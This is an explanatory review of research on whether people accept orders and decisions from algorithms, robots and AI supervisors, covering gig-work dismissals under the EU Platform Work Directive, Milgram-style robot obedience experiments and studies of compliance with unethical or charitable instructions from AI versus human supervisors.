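# Orders and decisions from machines and from people: authority, being heard and acceptance

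## What it means to accept an order or a decision from a machine

Software and robots now assign work, set pay, screen job applicants and end contracts, which managers and officials used to do. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars study whether people follow a machine's instructions, whether they think its decisions are fair, and how they act when they disagree. Long before machines took on these tasks, psychologists found that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they have had a chance to speak. It is unclear how far this holds when they are speaking to a program.

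A courier who delivers meals through an app might lose the work because of late deliveries. A manager might phone to tell her, or the app might close her account and show a short message. The reason and the lost income are the same either way. The second case is common in platform work. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps and that many of them can lose their income overnight in this way. The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) is partly a response. According to the National Law Review, it requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate such a worker's contract or account. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The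 Brussels Times, 2 December 2026) reports that it also gives workers human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them. Member states had until 2 December to put the rules into national law. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three of the 27 that had done so.

The courier's case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people resist a dismissal more, or less, when it comes from software than when a person gives it for the same reason. The second is whether the courier would take the dismissal better if she could first explain the late deliveries. Who makes the decision and whether she is heard can vary independently, since a manager can dismiss her by text message without hearing from her, and an app can collect her explanation before it closes the account. If an experiment compares a manager who listens with an app that does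 not, researchers therefore cannot tell which of the two factors caused any difference in acceptance.

### Orders, advice and decisions

An order (researchers also write "directive") is an instruction that its giver expects the receiver to follow, whereas the receiver is free to ignore advice. The app gives the courier an order when it sends her to a certain restaurant and lowers her rating if she refuses, even if the company calls it something else. Marking the busy streets on her map is advice. A dismissal is a decision about her, and it takes effect whether or not she cooperates. Sensitive decisions are those with serious or morally charged consequences for a person, such as decisions about dismissal, punishment, pay and rejection for a job.

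Acceptance means going along with an order or a decision. Accepting an order mostly means obeying it. Accepting a decision may mean continuing to work after a pay cut, or leaving a job without suing or taking revenge. Researchers either observe such conduct or ask people for ratings. Neither amounts to agreement, since a dismissed courier may leave quietly because she cannot afford a lawyer.

Whether a courier obeys a platform's order depends in part on perceived authority, her belief that whoever gives an order is entitled to give it and to have it obeyed. Legitimacy is the broader judgement that a decision-maker holds and uses power rightfully. She may accept that the platform is entitled to assign her deliveries, and follow its orders, while thinking that it has no right to end contracts by formula. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the process behind a decision, as distinct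 from the result, so people can consider a procedure fair even when the decision goes against them.

Voice is a chance for the person affected to state her view to whoever decides. It can have instrumental value, as a way to change the result. For example, the courier might show that a restaurant caused the delays. It can also have non-instrumental value, as a sign of respect, even when the result is already fixed. Its instrumental value depends on discretion, the decision-maker's freedom to depart from a fixed rule. If the program closes every account with more than ten late deliveries in a month, the courier's explanation can at most correct the count.

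The usual remedy when people distrust automated decisions is a human in the loop, a person who makes, checks or can change a decision that a machine prepares. The term covers both a manager who reads the courier's file and one who approves two hundred proposed dismissals in a morning. In *We and It*, a review of 118 experiments from psychology, economics, computer science and other fields, Chugunova and Sele (2020) leave open whether nominal human involvement is enough to remove people's reluctance or whether the human must keep real power to decide. They also ask whether, if nominal involvement is enough, it would be defensible to let people believe a human is involved when none is.

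### Why research on machine advice does not settle the matter

Most of the experimental work concerns advice, and its two best-known results seem to contradict each other. "Algorithm aversion" is a reluctance to use an algorithm even where it outperforms people; "algorithm appreciation" is a preference for its advice over a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, who introduced the second term, measured how far people move towards advice:

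weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants guessed a stranger's weight, received advice and could then change their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they believed the same figure came from other people. A 45% shift would take a guess of 143 pounds to 152 if the advice was 163. Logg and colleagues also point out that readers have often overstated the findings of the 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that made "algorithm aversion" famous. That paper showed that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, but participants who had not seen it make mistakes chose it more often than human judgement.

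Much of the remaining conflict between studies comes from what the researchers compared. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that studies that found aversion tended to compare the machine with a doctor or other expert, while studies that found appreciation tended to compare it with another participant. They produced both results by changing only how they described the two advisers. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27), and prefer humans otherwise (d = −0.50), where d is the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, in standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example where people prefer AI and job interviews as an example where they prefer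 humans, and a dismissal seems closer to a job interview.

Acceptance also depends on who makes the final decision. In the published version of their review, which covers 138 experiments, Chugunova and Sele (2022) conclude that people willingly rely on algorithmic support, sometimes too much, but resist fully ceding the decision. In the earlier version, they had called this a hypothesis based on relatively few studies. Later evidence supports it. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analysed 287 effects from 136 studies and found a small overall reluctance to accept AI in place of a human (d = −0.150). After adjustment for other differences between the studies, acceptance was 0.335 lower where the AI acted itself than where it gave non-binding advice.

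The advice experiments are weak grounds for inferring that people resist orders from machines most of all because an order denies them the last word. Participants in those experiments are users who decide how much to rely on a tool, and if they ignore it, they make a worse estimate. The courier did not choose the app as her adviser, and she loses her job if she ignores it. An adviser's influence comes mainly from seeming competent, which Hou and Jung call expert power and treat as one of six kinds of power over others. An order can rest on office, or on control over pay, with no show of expertise. The large meta-analysis has little evidence on such orders either, since Li and colleagues classed 254 of their 287 effects as cases where the outcome affected only the user. When Chugunova and Sele considered people subject to decisions by automated managers in 2020, they had about half a dozen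 experiments to draw on, and the results were mixed. People obeyed a robot, though they protested more than they did with a human, and workers in one warehouse thought an algorithm's assignments fairer than a manager's. In another experiment, participants disliked robots that held the rank of supervisor.

### Fairness, obedience, effort and retaliation

The same order or decision from a machine can score well on one measure of acceptance and badly on another, because the measures assess different things.

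A fairness rating has no consequences for the person who gives it, and it records a judgement that may include a view about what machines should be doing at all. Some studies keep the procedure the same and vary only whether a human or a machine follows it. Researchers call the resulting difference in ratings the fairness gap. Obedience depends on perceived authority and on the consequences of refusing, so a person can obey an order that she rates as unfair. Effort is harder for an employer to enforce than obedience, since a courier may accept every delivery and ride slowly. When nobody checks, people keep working hard in large part for social reasons, such as pressure from colleagues or the wish not to let somebody down. People retaliate only if they are angry, and they usually get angry only if someone meant to do harm.

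Machines weaken several of these motives. The most robust finding in the review by Chugunova and Sele is that people respond to automated agents with less emotion, enjoying good outcomes less and resenting bad ones less. In one experiment, participants judged coercive acts by a computer less unjust than the same acts by a human, and retaliated less. Weaker social feeling also has drawbacks. Participants were more willing to lie about a coin toss for money when they reported to a computer, and workers on an experimental assembly line produced less alongside automated teammates. The findings on effort are mixed, however. Credit officers in a field experiment worked harder when they expected input from a decision-support system than from a colleague. Still, a company that automates decisions may find that people react with less anger but also do less work.

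How a study collects its data therefore affects what it can show. In a vignette experiment, people read an invented case, such as the courier's, and say how they would judge it or what they would do. The method suits dismissals, because universities will not let researchers fire people for an experiment, and it allows researchers to change only one word, such as "manager" to "algorithm". It cannot show what people would do if they had something to lose by acting. In an incentivised experiment, decisions change the participants' real earnings, so someone who wants to punish an unfair cut may have to pay to do so. That makes the anger credible, but the sums are small and the participants' dealings with each other end within the hour. Field experiments come closer to working life. In one that Chugunova and Sele describe, a chatbot making sales calls did as well as experienced staff when customers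 were not told about it, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the company disclosed the chatbot beforehand. Customers who knew said that the bot was less knowledgeable, although an analysis of the calls found no difference in performance.

Vignettes and other low-stakes designs dominate the evidence. Li and colleagues classed 160 of their 287 effects as behavioural, but only 7 of the 287 came from real-world settings and only 72 involved extra incentives. At least half of the behavioural effects therefore came from choices with neither a real setting nor additional money at stake. In their full model, behavioural measures showed lower acceptance of AI than attitudes did, by 0.266. This comparison is between different studies, so it does not show that the same people say one thing and do another, but it is reason enough not to use fairness ratings to predict behaviour. Zehnle, Hildebrand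 and Valenzuela (2025), whose meta-analysis of consumers found an average effect of d = −0.21, go further and argue that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

The date of an experiment also matters, because participants who read "computer" in 2012 pictured something different from what participants picture in 2026. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance has risen by about 0.02 per year of publication. Taken at face value, that rate would close the average gap they found in seven or eight years.

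Experiments also differ in whose reactions they measure. *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, a 2021 review, calls the people a decision targets "second parties" and those who observe its effects "third parties". It also warns against relying too heavily on vignettes. The courier is a second party, and her reaction may differ from those of her colleagues and customers, who are third parties. She has lost income and wants it back, while onlookers have only the principle to consider and may be stricter about it. In one experiment covered in Chugunova and Sele's review, participants punished others for handing an algorithm a task that determined a third person's earnings. Onlookers can also be more lenient. In another study, observers put less blame on a doctor whose mistake followed a computer's bad recommendation. Participants in most vignette studies fall awkwardly between the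 two groups because they are onlookers imagining themselves as the person affected.

### Acceptance as a cost

Economists have a practical interest in whether people accept a machine's decisions. A company that automates dismissals will count the managers' hours saved and perhaps the errors avoided, but it should also count how the people affected respond. Resentment may lead to slower work among those who stay, to disputes, or to resignations that leave the company with posts to fill. Suppose that software saves €50 on each decision, but one extra person in a hundred brings a dispute that costs €6,000 to settle. The extra disputes then cost an expected €60 per decision, €10 more than the software saves. The same calculation applies to a hearing before the decision, which takes time but may pay for itself by preventing disputes.

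Using machines can bring a net benefit even when people work less well alongside them. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, describes experiments by Beer and colleagues in which automating part of a joint project made the human workers less productive but led to more projects being finished, and faster. Chugunova and Sele suggest that, because people react to machines with less emotion, a company may risk less of a backlash when software makes its unpopular decisions. That would help the employer, but it is less clearly good for a courier dismissed by software, because disputes also bring wrong decisions to light, and a dismissal that nobody contests may still be a mistake.

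## Orders from a robot to continue an unpleasant task

To find out whether people obey a machine, researchers need a machine that tells participants to continue a task they want to stop. Such studies are modelled on Stanley Milgram's work in the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that, and 65% went all the way to the strongest one, according to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*. Many participants were badly distressed. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) kept Milgram's method of pressing people to continue when they wanted to stop, but replaced the shocks with a boring task.

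### Eighty minutes of renaming files

Participants in a University of Manitoba experiment used a computer to change the endings of file names from .jpg to .png by hand. The first batch had 10 files, and later ones had 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. Nobody told the participants how many batches there would be. The researchers said they needed the data for machine-learning software. They told participants twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they felt they had given enough data. Two of the researchers, Young and Cormier, describe the set-up in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014).

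An experimenter called Jim sat at another desk. For about half of the participants, Jim was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and for the others, a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. When a participant tried to stop, Jim replied, "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant insisted, Jim said that there was not enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it. One more objection ended the session. If a participant went back to work and later tried to quit again, Jim started again with the first, mildest reply.

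An operator in the next room chose the robot's words and gestures, a method that researchers call "Wizard of Oz". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, which quotes the paper at length, the researchers told participants that they were testing an advanced robot for the engineering department and that it needed "thinking time". A light blinked on its chest during these pauses, while the operator prepared a reply.

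With the man, 12 of 14 participants (86%) kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 6 of 13 (46%) with the robot. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty, so the man probably had more authority, but the groups were small and the size of his advantage is very uncertain. The robot's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 75%. In *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), a technical report on the same work, Cormier and colleagues limit the finding to "our particular robot".

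Young and Cormier had expected people to ignore the robot and were surprised by the 46%. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the robot. Some people finish a dull job because they agreed to do it, and the experiment had no group that faced the same task with only a written notice asking them to continue.

Participants argued with the robot, proposed compromises and reminded it that they were free to leave, and many then went back to work. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that they protested significantly more to the robot than to the man. Their complaints to the robot were cruder and sometimes included swearing. They also chatted with it more freely, and someone asked whether it could dance.

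Participants' remarks about who was in charge were mixed. According to Vice, 76% found the robot a legitimate authority, though they had trouble explaining why. Since only 46% obeyed to the end, some of those who called it legitimate must have quit anyway. Others suspected that the robot had broken down but carried on. Some realised that a person was controlling it. When the robot ended a session and told participants that it was reporting this to the scientist in charge, several seemed uneasy or ashamed, and one of them, worried about what a human would think, pleaded, "No! Don't tell him that!" Cormier and colleagues also noticed this and wrote that people may shift authority from the robot to a person.

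### Other robots, and electric shocks

The Nao may have kept fewer participants working to the end than the man did because it was small and looked harmless. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, tried two other machines on the renaming task. A disc-shaped robot, like a robot vacuum cleaner, kept 38% of participants working to the end, and a machine that looked like a computer server kept 50%. They did not find an effect of the machine's body, or of whether participants believed that it acted by itself, but their groups were too small to rule out moderate effects. They suggest that the machine's perceived status as an authority may matter more. Their figures for the man (86%) and the Nao (46%) are the same as in 2013 and seem to come from the same sessions, so they don't independently confirm the gap.

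A Polish team, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), has since run the task with Pepper, a humanoid robot about twice as tall as the Nao. Either the robot or a human experimenter prodded participants who paused for more than ten seconds. SWPS University, where the team works, reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% the human, a gap of 12 points compared with 40 in Manitoba. Output differed more. Participants renamed an average of 224 files under the robot, 37% fewer than the 355 under the human. They also took an average of 82 seconds per file with the robot and 23 with the human, but a few people who almost stopped working probably inflated the 82 seconds, since 224 files at that speed would take five hours. The file count is more reliable, and it suggests that people who keep working for a robot may still get less done.

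The gap also appears when a dull task is difficult. Haring and colleagues (2019) asked people to find targets in blurry radar images and had a coach urge them on when they wanted to stop. They continued for another 28 minutes on average with a human coach and about 10 with a robot, whether or not the robot looked human.

The experiment closest to Milgram's original found no gap between obedience to a robot and obedience to a person. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used a shortened, milder version of the procedure known as "obedience lite". Either a professor or a humanoid robot told participants to press a row of ten buttons, each of which supposedly gave a stronger shock than the last to a person in the next room. In each version, 90% of the 20 participants (18 people) pressed all ten buttons, according to Science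 in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*.

These results don't establish that people obey robots more readily when the order is cruel. Because 90% obeyed the professor, obedience to the robot could hardly have been higher, and with 20 people per group the data are compatible with a true difference of nearly 20 points in either direction. The tasks also differ in length. Pressing ten buttons is quick, while renaming files for an hour gives people time to question why a toy-sized robot should decide when they can leave. Some participants may also have doubted that a university would let a robot order real electric shocks. The study does show that replacing the experimenter with a robot does not by itself remove the pressure to obey, even when the order seems to hurt someone. Experiments on unethical instructions from AI supervisors examine that problem in a workplace.

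### Why a robot in charge may be less persuasive

Giving a robot a higher rank does not reliably make people follow it. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) expected that it would, as it usually does between humans, but found the opposite. They had 32 people aged 18 to 41 solve memory tasks and puzzles with the robot Pepper. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter. It called them in and asked them to sit down, and no human was in the room. Saunderson watched by camera and saw that most were visibly uncomfortable at first. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. Every participant did the tasks twice, first with Pepper offering money for correct answers and then with Pepper imposing penalties for wrong ones (University of Toronto, *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*).

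Participants gave an answer, heard the robot's suggestion and then gave a final answer, and Saunderson and Nejat measured how far the suggestion changed their answers. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that Pepper was around 60% persuasive with both men and women when it acted as a helper. As the experimenter, it persuaded only about 25% of men and 45% of women. Saunderson speculates that men may have felt threatened by a robot with authority over them, but the group had only 16 people, so the comparison is between a handful of men and a handful of women.

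Saunderson's main explanation is legitimacy. He argues that people accept an authority when they feel that they share an identity and goals with it and trust it to reach those goals. Pepper had neither advantage, since it was plainly not human and most participants had probably never met a social robot before. The Academy of Marketing Science's *Why Who Leads a Human–Robot Team Matters* describes a similar preference in health-care studies, where customers responded less favourably to service teams led by a robot than to teams in which the robot assisted.

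The Toronto experiment is limited as evidence about orders because the robot only made suggestions, so it measured the influence of advice from a high-ranking machine. Its two groups also differed in more than the robot's rank. The helper robot came with a scientist who had introduced it and was running the session, and he may have added to its persuasiveness.

*Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested legitimacy directly in three preregistered experiments with 431 people in total. (Preregistering an experiment means publishing the plan before collecting data, so that researchers cannot choose the analysis to suit the result.) Participants worked online on a simulated team task, using a continuous scale to decide how to allocate resources under uncertainty. Whoever held power controlled the final decisions and the bonuses.

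In their first two experiments, Cao and colleagues gave power to either a robot or a human. They used cues about competence and fair procedure to make that power look justified or unjustified, or gave no explanation for it. People complied more with a robot whose power looked legitimate than with one whose power did not. The third experiment compared a robot leader with a human leader without these cues. Participants considered the robot less legitimate and complied with it less, and the difference in perceived legitimacy statistically accounted for the difference in compliance.

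Together these experiments make a better case than either part would alone. The third only had participants rate legitimacy, and someone who disliked the robot's decisions for another reason might have rated it as less legitimate. The first two avoid this problem because the researchers, not the participants, determined how legitimate the power looked. They show that a good justification makes people more compliant with a robot, but not that it would make them as compliant as they would be with a human. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their manipulation of legitimacy was fairly weak and that the robot was mostly a virtual one. Adjusting a figure on a screen is also very different from renaming files for 80 minutes.

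Legitimacy could explain why the evidence on rank is inconsistent. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites one experiment in which people teamed with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority. Another experiment also found more compliance with a robot in charge. In *What If It Is Wrong*, Karli, Cao and Huang (2023) had 38 people pretend to cook with a robot arm that handed them ingredients. As a supervisor, the arm gave spoken step-by-step instructions. As a subordinate, it told participants that it was still learning, and waited for them to ask for each item. This change in speech was enough for people to rate the supervisor's authority higher, although the arm had no face or body. People also expect someone to call out the steps in a kitchen, so the supervisor's role may have seemed natural.

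In each recipe, the arm handed over one wrong ingredient, such as a mushroom in place of a sausage. People still tended to go along with the supervisor. One participant asked, "What if it is wrong?", checked the recipe and put the mushroom in the pot. The experiment did not include a human supervisor, so it cannot show whether people would have resisted a human head chef more or less. Nobody had to eat the soup, so the stakes were also low.

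### Whose authority the participants obeyed

There is a good case that the robot's authority in the Manitoba study came from the scientists, and that participants were obeying them rather than the robot. The participants had come to a university, a researcher had introduced the robot, and in its last prod the robot said that "the experiment" required them to continue. None of its four prods mentioned anything the robot itself wanted. The psychologists Alex Haslam and Steven Reicher argue, in a related account of Milgram's results, that people follow an authority because they identify with it. On that account, participants who cared about research would have carried on for its sake, whoever or whatever asked them.

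Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that, across the field's experiments with robot experimenters and coaches, a human researcher first had to give the robot its role. They also discuss a lifelike android modelled on a famous professor. It got people to take a USB key from a hidden box and to shred documents, but only because they knew of the professor's achievements and found the android credible.

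Borrowed authority can explain why 46% of participants obeyed the robot, but it less easily explains why 86% obeyed the man, because both gave orders on behalf of the same university. One possible explanation is that authority weakens when the person who holds it is out of the room. Milgram found that obedience fell sharply when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. Participants may have seen the actor in the lab coat as the institution in person, and the robot as a device relaying orders from a scientist elsewhere. If so, they obeyed the robot less because the scientist was absent, and the result is weak evidence about how people respond to machines as such.

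If people obey a robot because they are obeying the human behind it, they should obey a robot they believe is remotely controlled more than one that seems to act alone. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no such difference. This is evidence against the idea that participants were obeying an operator, but they may still have been obeying the university, which was equally present in both cases.

Robots often have little authority when nobody has introduced them. Chang and colleagues cite cases in which the public ignored a robot that asked people to keep a safe distance from each other, and in which children abused robots. In another study, a patrolling robot that watched over food discouraged people from taking it, but less than a human who sat there quietly. However, when Agrawal and Williams (2018) placed a robot at the exit of a building to send people another way, about 60% complied, although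 nobody had told them that it had any right to give directions. People may still have assumed that the owner of the building had put it there.

Chang and colleagues tried to give a robot authority without any sponsor. They interviewed 11 researchers about how they stop participants from noticing a robot's hidden operator, then had a Pepper robot behave in ways that hint at one. It held open-ended conversations, replied after irregular delays, moved at uneven speeds and seemed to know what people were doing without looking at them. In an online experiment with 942 people who watched videos of the robot, these behaviours made participants comply with more of its requests, even though they rated its authority lower. People can therefore do what a robot asks without believing that it is entitled to ask. But some of the extra compliance may have come from participants suspecting that a person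 was controlling the robot.

The most plausible reading is that most of the robot's authority came from the institution and that the robot conveyed it less well than a person did. An experiment could settle this by keeping the robot and its words the same while changing whom it represents, for example a respected laboratory, an unknown company or nobody, but none of these studies did so.

It hardly matters to an employer that a machine's authority comes from the people it acts for, because a human manager's does too. The app that sends a courier to a restaurant acts for the company that pays her, so she has a much stronger reason to obey than a volunteer who can leave an experiment at any time. The experiments therefore probably understate how often workers would obey a machine, though they may show more accurately how much workers would argue with it. Cao and colleagues' results also suggest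 that workers would comply more if the company explained why the machine has its role, and Saunderson and Nejat's suggest that it would help to present the machine as an assistant to a named manager.

More compliance is not always desirable. Companies may count on workers to notice when a machine's instruction makes no sense, which would make those workers an informal human in the loop. The participants who thought the robot was broken kept renaming files anyway, and the one who checked the recipe also noticed a problem but did not stop. A worker in that position needs someone to call who can cancel the instruction, and permission to stop until that person answers.

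## Unethical and ethical instructions from an AI supervisor

Companies also depend on workers to resist instructions that make commercial sense but are wrong, such as an order to pay parents less because they take more sick days. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 people to test whether it matters if such an order comes from a human or an AI. Participants followed the order somewhat less when it came from an AI supervisor. However, in a set of Chinese experiments, people also followed instructions to do good less when they came from an AI supervisor, so the first result probably has little to do with conscience.

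### A pay cut for a single parent

Lanz and colleagues used the same invented case in their first three experiments. Participants, recruited on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, played an HR officer in a company that had to save money. They first proposed a pay cut of between $0 and $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant who earned $38,500 and was raising a two-year-old alone. Their supervisor then told them that single parents are likely to miss more work than the average employee and that the cut should therefore be $4,151. After this instruction, participants made a final proposal. The case did not mention how well Williams worked, so being a single parent was the only reason for a larger cut. A separate group of 151 people rated the instruction 2.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right).

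The supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior HR specialist, or CompNet, an AI program that companies used for calculations and HR decisions. To make the message an order rather than advice, Lanz and colleagues told participants that the supervisor assessed their performance and controlled their pay and promotion. They used Logg and colleagues' formula for weight on advice to measure compliance. In the first experiment, participants moved 31% of the way towards the human supervisor's figure and 24% of the way towards the AI's (d = 0.24). Someone who began with a cut of $1,000 would have ended at about $1,980 under Davie and $1,760 under CompNet.

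These were statements about what people would do in a story. In the fourth experiment, 320 participants believed they were deciding a real person's earnings. Each recommended a bonus of up to a dollar for a partner who was about to do a short concentration task. The partner's profile, which Lanz and colleagues had made up, described an unemployed single parent with a child under three. The supervisor wrote in a chat box that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted, and that the bonus should be 8 cents, when the average was 50. Participants moved their first offer 40% of the way toward 8 cents when the supervisor was human and 29% when it was an AI (d = 0.29). At those rates, a first offer of 50 cents would fall to 33 cents for the human and 38 cents for the AI. Lanz and colleagues told participants afterwards that nobody had lost any money.

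Participants in the fourth experiment could also earn up to 20 cents if their recommendation matched the partner's performance, so some may have followed the supervisor because they thought the forecast was accurate. But people often trust an algorithm's forecasts more than a person's, so this motive should have favoured the AI and is unlikely to explain why the human supervisor had more influence.

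### Whether the supervisor seems able to think and feel

Lanz and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived mind, the impression that a supervisor can think, plan and feel emotions such as empathy. In the first experiment, participants saw less mind in CompNet than in Davie, and those who saw more mind in their supervisor complied more. Lanz and colleagues also used a language model to compare participants' written reasons with four possible explanations. The reasons matched perceived mind best (r = 0.28), but they matched the belief that the supervisor was prejudiced almost as closely (r = 0.27), so this analysis could not separate the two explanations.

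They therefore varied perceived mind directly. The second experiment had two AI supervisors: one with a human name, a human-like voice, high computing power and the ability to feel emotions, and one with a robotic voice that lacked both high computing power and the ability to feel emotions. The third experiment had two human supervisors, one known for empathy and foresight and one who struggled with both. The table ranks all six groups by how much mind participants saw in the supervisor.

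| Supervisor | Experiment | Perceived mind (1–7) | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without emotions | Second | 2.5 | 27% |
| AI (CompNet) | Third | 2.7 | 27% |
| AI with emotions | Second | 3.3 | 27% |
| Human with little empathy or foresight | Third | 3.6 | 26% |
| Experienced human | Second | 4.4 | 37% |
| Human with empathy and foresight | Third | 5.1 | 42% |

Compliance is flat across the first four rows and higher only in the last two, so it does not rise steadily with perceived mind. Perhaps a supervisor needs a certain minimum of perceived mind before people comply more, and neither version of the AI reached it, but this comparison spans two experiments and is only suggestive. Participants in the third experiment may also have ignored the manager simply because someone who cannot think things through is a bad manager. The description removed both his empathy and his foresight,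 so we cannot tell which one mattered.

Lanz and colleagues expected the AI with emotions to get more compliance than the one without, and suggest that people may also have blamed it more for discriminating. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* offers some support. In that research, people put more blame on an AI when they saw more mind in it. (One version of the AI was called Tony and liked to play the guitar.)

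### Who complied less with the AI

Lanz and colleagues used a method called a causal forest on the first experiment to find out which employees differed most in their response to the two supervisors. The method repeatedly sorts participants into small groups of similar people and, within each group, compares those who had the AI with those who had the human. It predicted that 90% of participants would comply less with the AI. The predicted differences ranged from 27 percentage points less compliance to 4 points more.

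The most important characteristic was "compliance without dissent", a general tendency to do whatever a boss says. It accounted for 37% of the splits the method made, compared with 21% for work experience and 12% for age. The gap was larger among people who scored high on this tendency, among older and more experienced workers and, surprisingly, among those who were optimistic about AI. These findings come from an exploratory analysis of one experiment, so they need to be replicated.

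The result for compliance without dissent makes sense if the most obedient employees habitually defer to people in charge and only partly count an AI as one. It is harder to explain by the idea that people apply stricter moral standards to machines, since there is no obvious reason why these employees should be the most alert to a machine's bad ethics.

### Requests to donate and volunteer

*Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports the six Chinese experiments, which had 1,642 participants in total, including 179 who took part only in pilot studies. Participants imagined that they worked for a company and said how much time, effort or money they would give to a good cause. A human or AI supervisor then recommended an amount, and the participants decided again. Xu and colleagues used the same formula as Lanz and colleagues to measure compliance.

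| Supervisor's recommendation | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 416 hours of environmental volunteering a year | 67% | 34% |
| 98,000 steps in a week for a disability charity | 64% | 45% |
| 5,600 yuan for a team member in hardship | 102% | 67% |
| 5,600 yuan after an earthquake (supervisor assesses the donation) | 72% | 50% |
| 5,600 yuan for a colleague's sick child | 72% | 47% |
| 416 hours of volunteering at a children's home | 72% | 42% |

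(A figure above 100% means that participants went past the recommendation on average.) The gaps in percentage points are larger than in the American experiments, but answers also varied more. The standardised differences that Xu and colleagues report are between 0.30 and 0.37, slightly larger than most of those that Lanz and colleagues found. The evidence from the first experiment is weak, since its gap was no longer statistically significant after Xu and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI. All six experiments measured only intentions, and no participant actually gave money or walked.

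Xu and colleagues think that people comply less with an AI because they worry less about what it thinks of them, a worry psychologists call evaluation apprehension. Participants did report less of it with the AI, but this accounted for only about a ninth of the gap in compliance in the experiment about the team member in hardship, and roughly two-fifths in the one about the sick child. In the hardship experiment, how much of a mind participants thought the supervisor had overall did not account for the gap, but how well they thought it could think and communicate explained some of it.

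The earthquake experiment is better evidence, because Xu and colleagues varied whether participants had anything to worry about. Half read that the supervisor would include the donation in a report on them, and half that the supervisor would assess only their work. When the donation counted, participants moved 72% of the way for the human and 50% for the AI. When it did not, the average across both supervisors fell to 26%, with no significant difference between them. With about 68 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, much of the human supervisor's advantage seems to have come from participants caring what the human thought of them. In Lanz and colleagues' study, by contrast, fear of a boss's revenge was only weakly related to the reasons participants gave.

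Making the AI seem more human helped in one of these experiments. Participants moved 62% of the way for "Archie", an AI that introduced itself in the first person, and 42% for "CyBer", which the text described in the third person. A human name and voice had made no difference when the instruction was to cut a single parent's pay. Xu and colleagues also report that the gap disappeared among people who readily see human traits in objects and animals, but this is less convincing because the estimated gap was 19 points in that group and 30 among the others, with widely overlapping margins of error.

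### Lack of authority or better moral judgement

An AI supervisor may have less authority than a human one, so its instructions have less effect whether they are good or bad. Taken alone, Lanz and colleagues' experiments might also suggest that people keep their moral judgement when a machine gives the orders and surrender it to a human boss. But people should then follow a machine's good instructions at least as readily as a person's, and the Chinese participants followed them less readily. Lower authority is a simpler explanation for both results.

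A rival explanation is that people feel more responsible for what they do on an AI's advice than on a person's. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers considered using sensitive personal information about job candidates. They took more responsibility for possible ethical breaches when an algorithm had recommended using the information than when the HR department had. People who cannot blame their supervisor might well refuse to cut a single parent's pay. But feeling more responsible should also make them more generous to a colleague in hardship, and the AI's recommendation made participants less generous than the human's did.

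*Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023) also provides direct evidence that people do not reliably correct machines on moral grounds. In its online experiments, participants who could correct a machine's bad decisions took advantage of those decisions instead.

The two sets of experiments differ in more than the ethics of the instructions, though. The pay cut hurt somebody else, while the donations and volunteering required participants to give up their own money or time. Someone who refuses to give away more than half of a bonus, or to volunteer for 416 of the year's 832 weekend hours, has not necessarily behaved badly. The participants also came from different countries, and neither team tested both good and bad instructions on the same population. Lanz and colleagues add that participants may have assumed that a human supervisor knew something about Williams that justified the cut. Complying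 for that reason would show trust in the supervisor's information rather than obedience.

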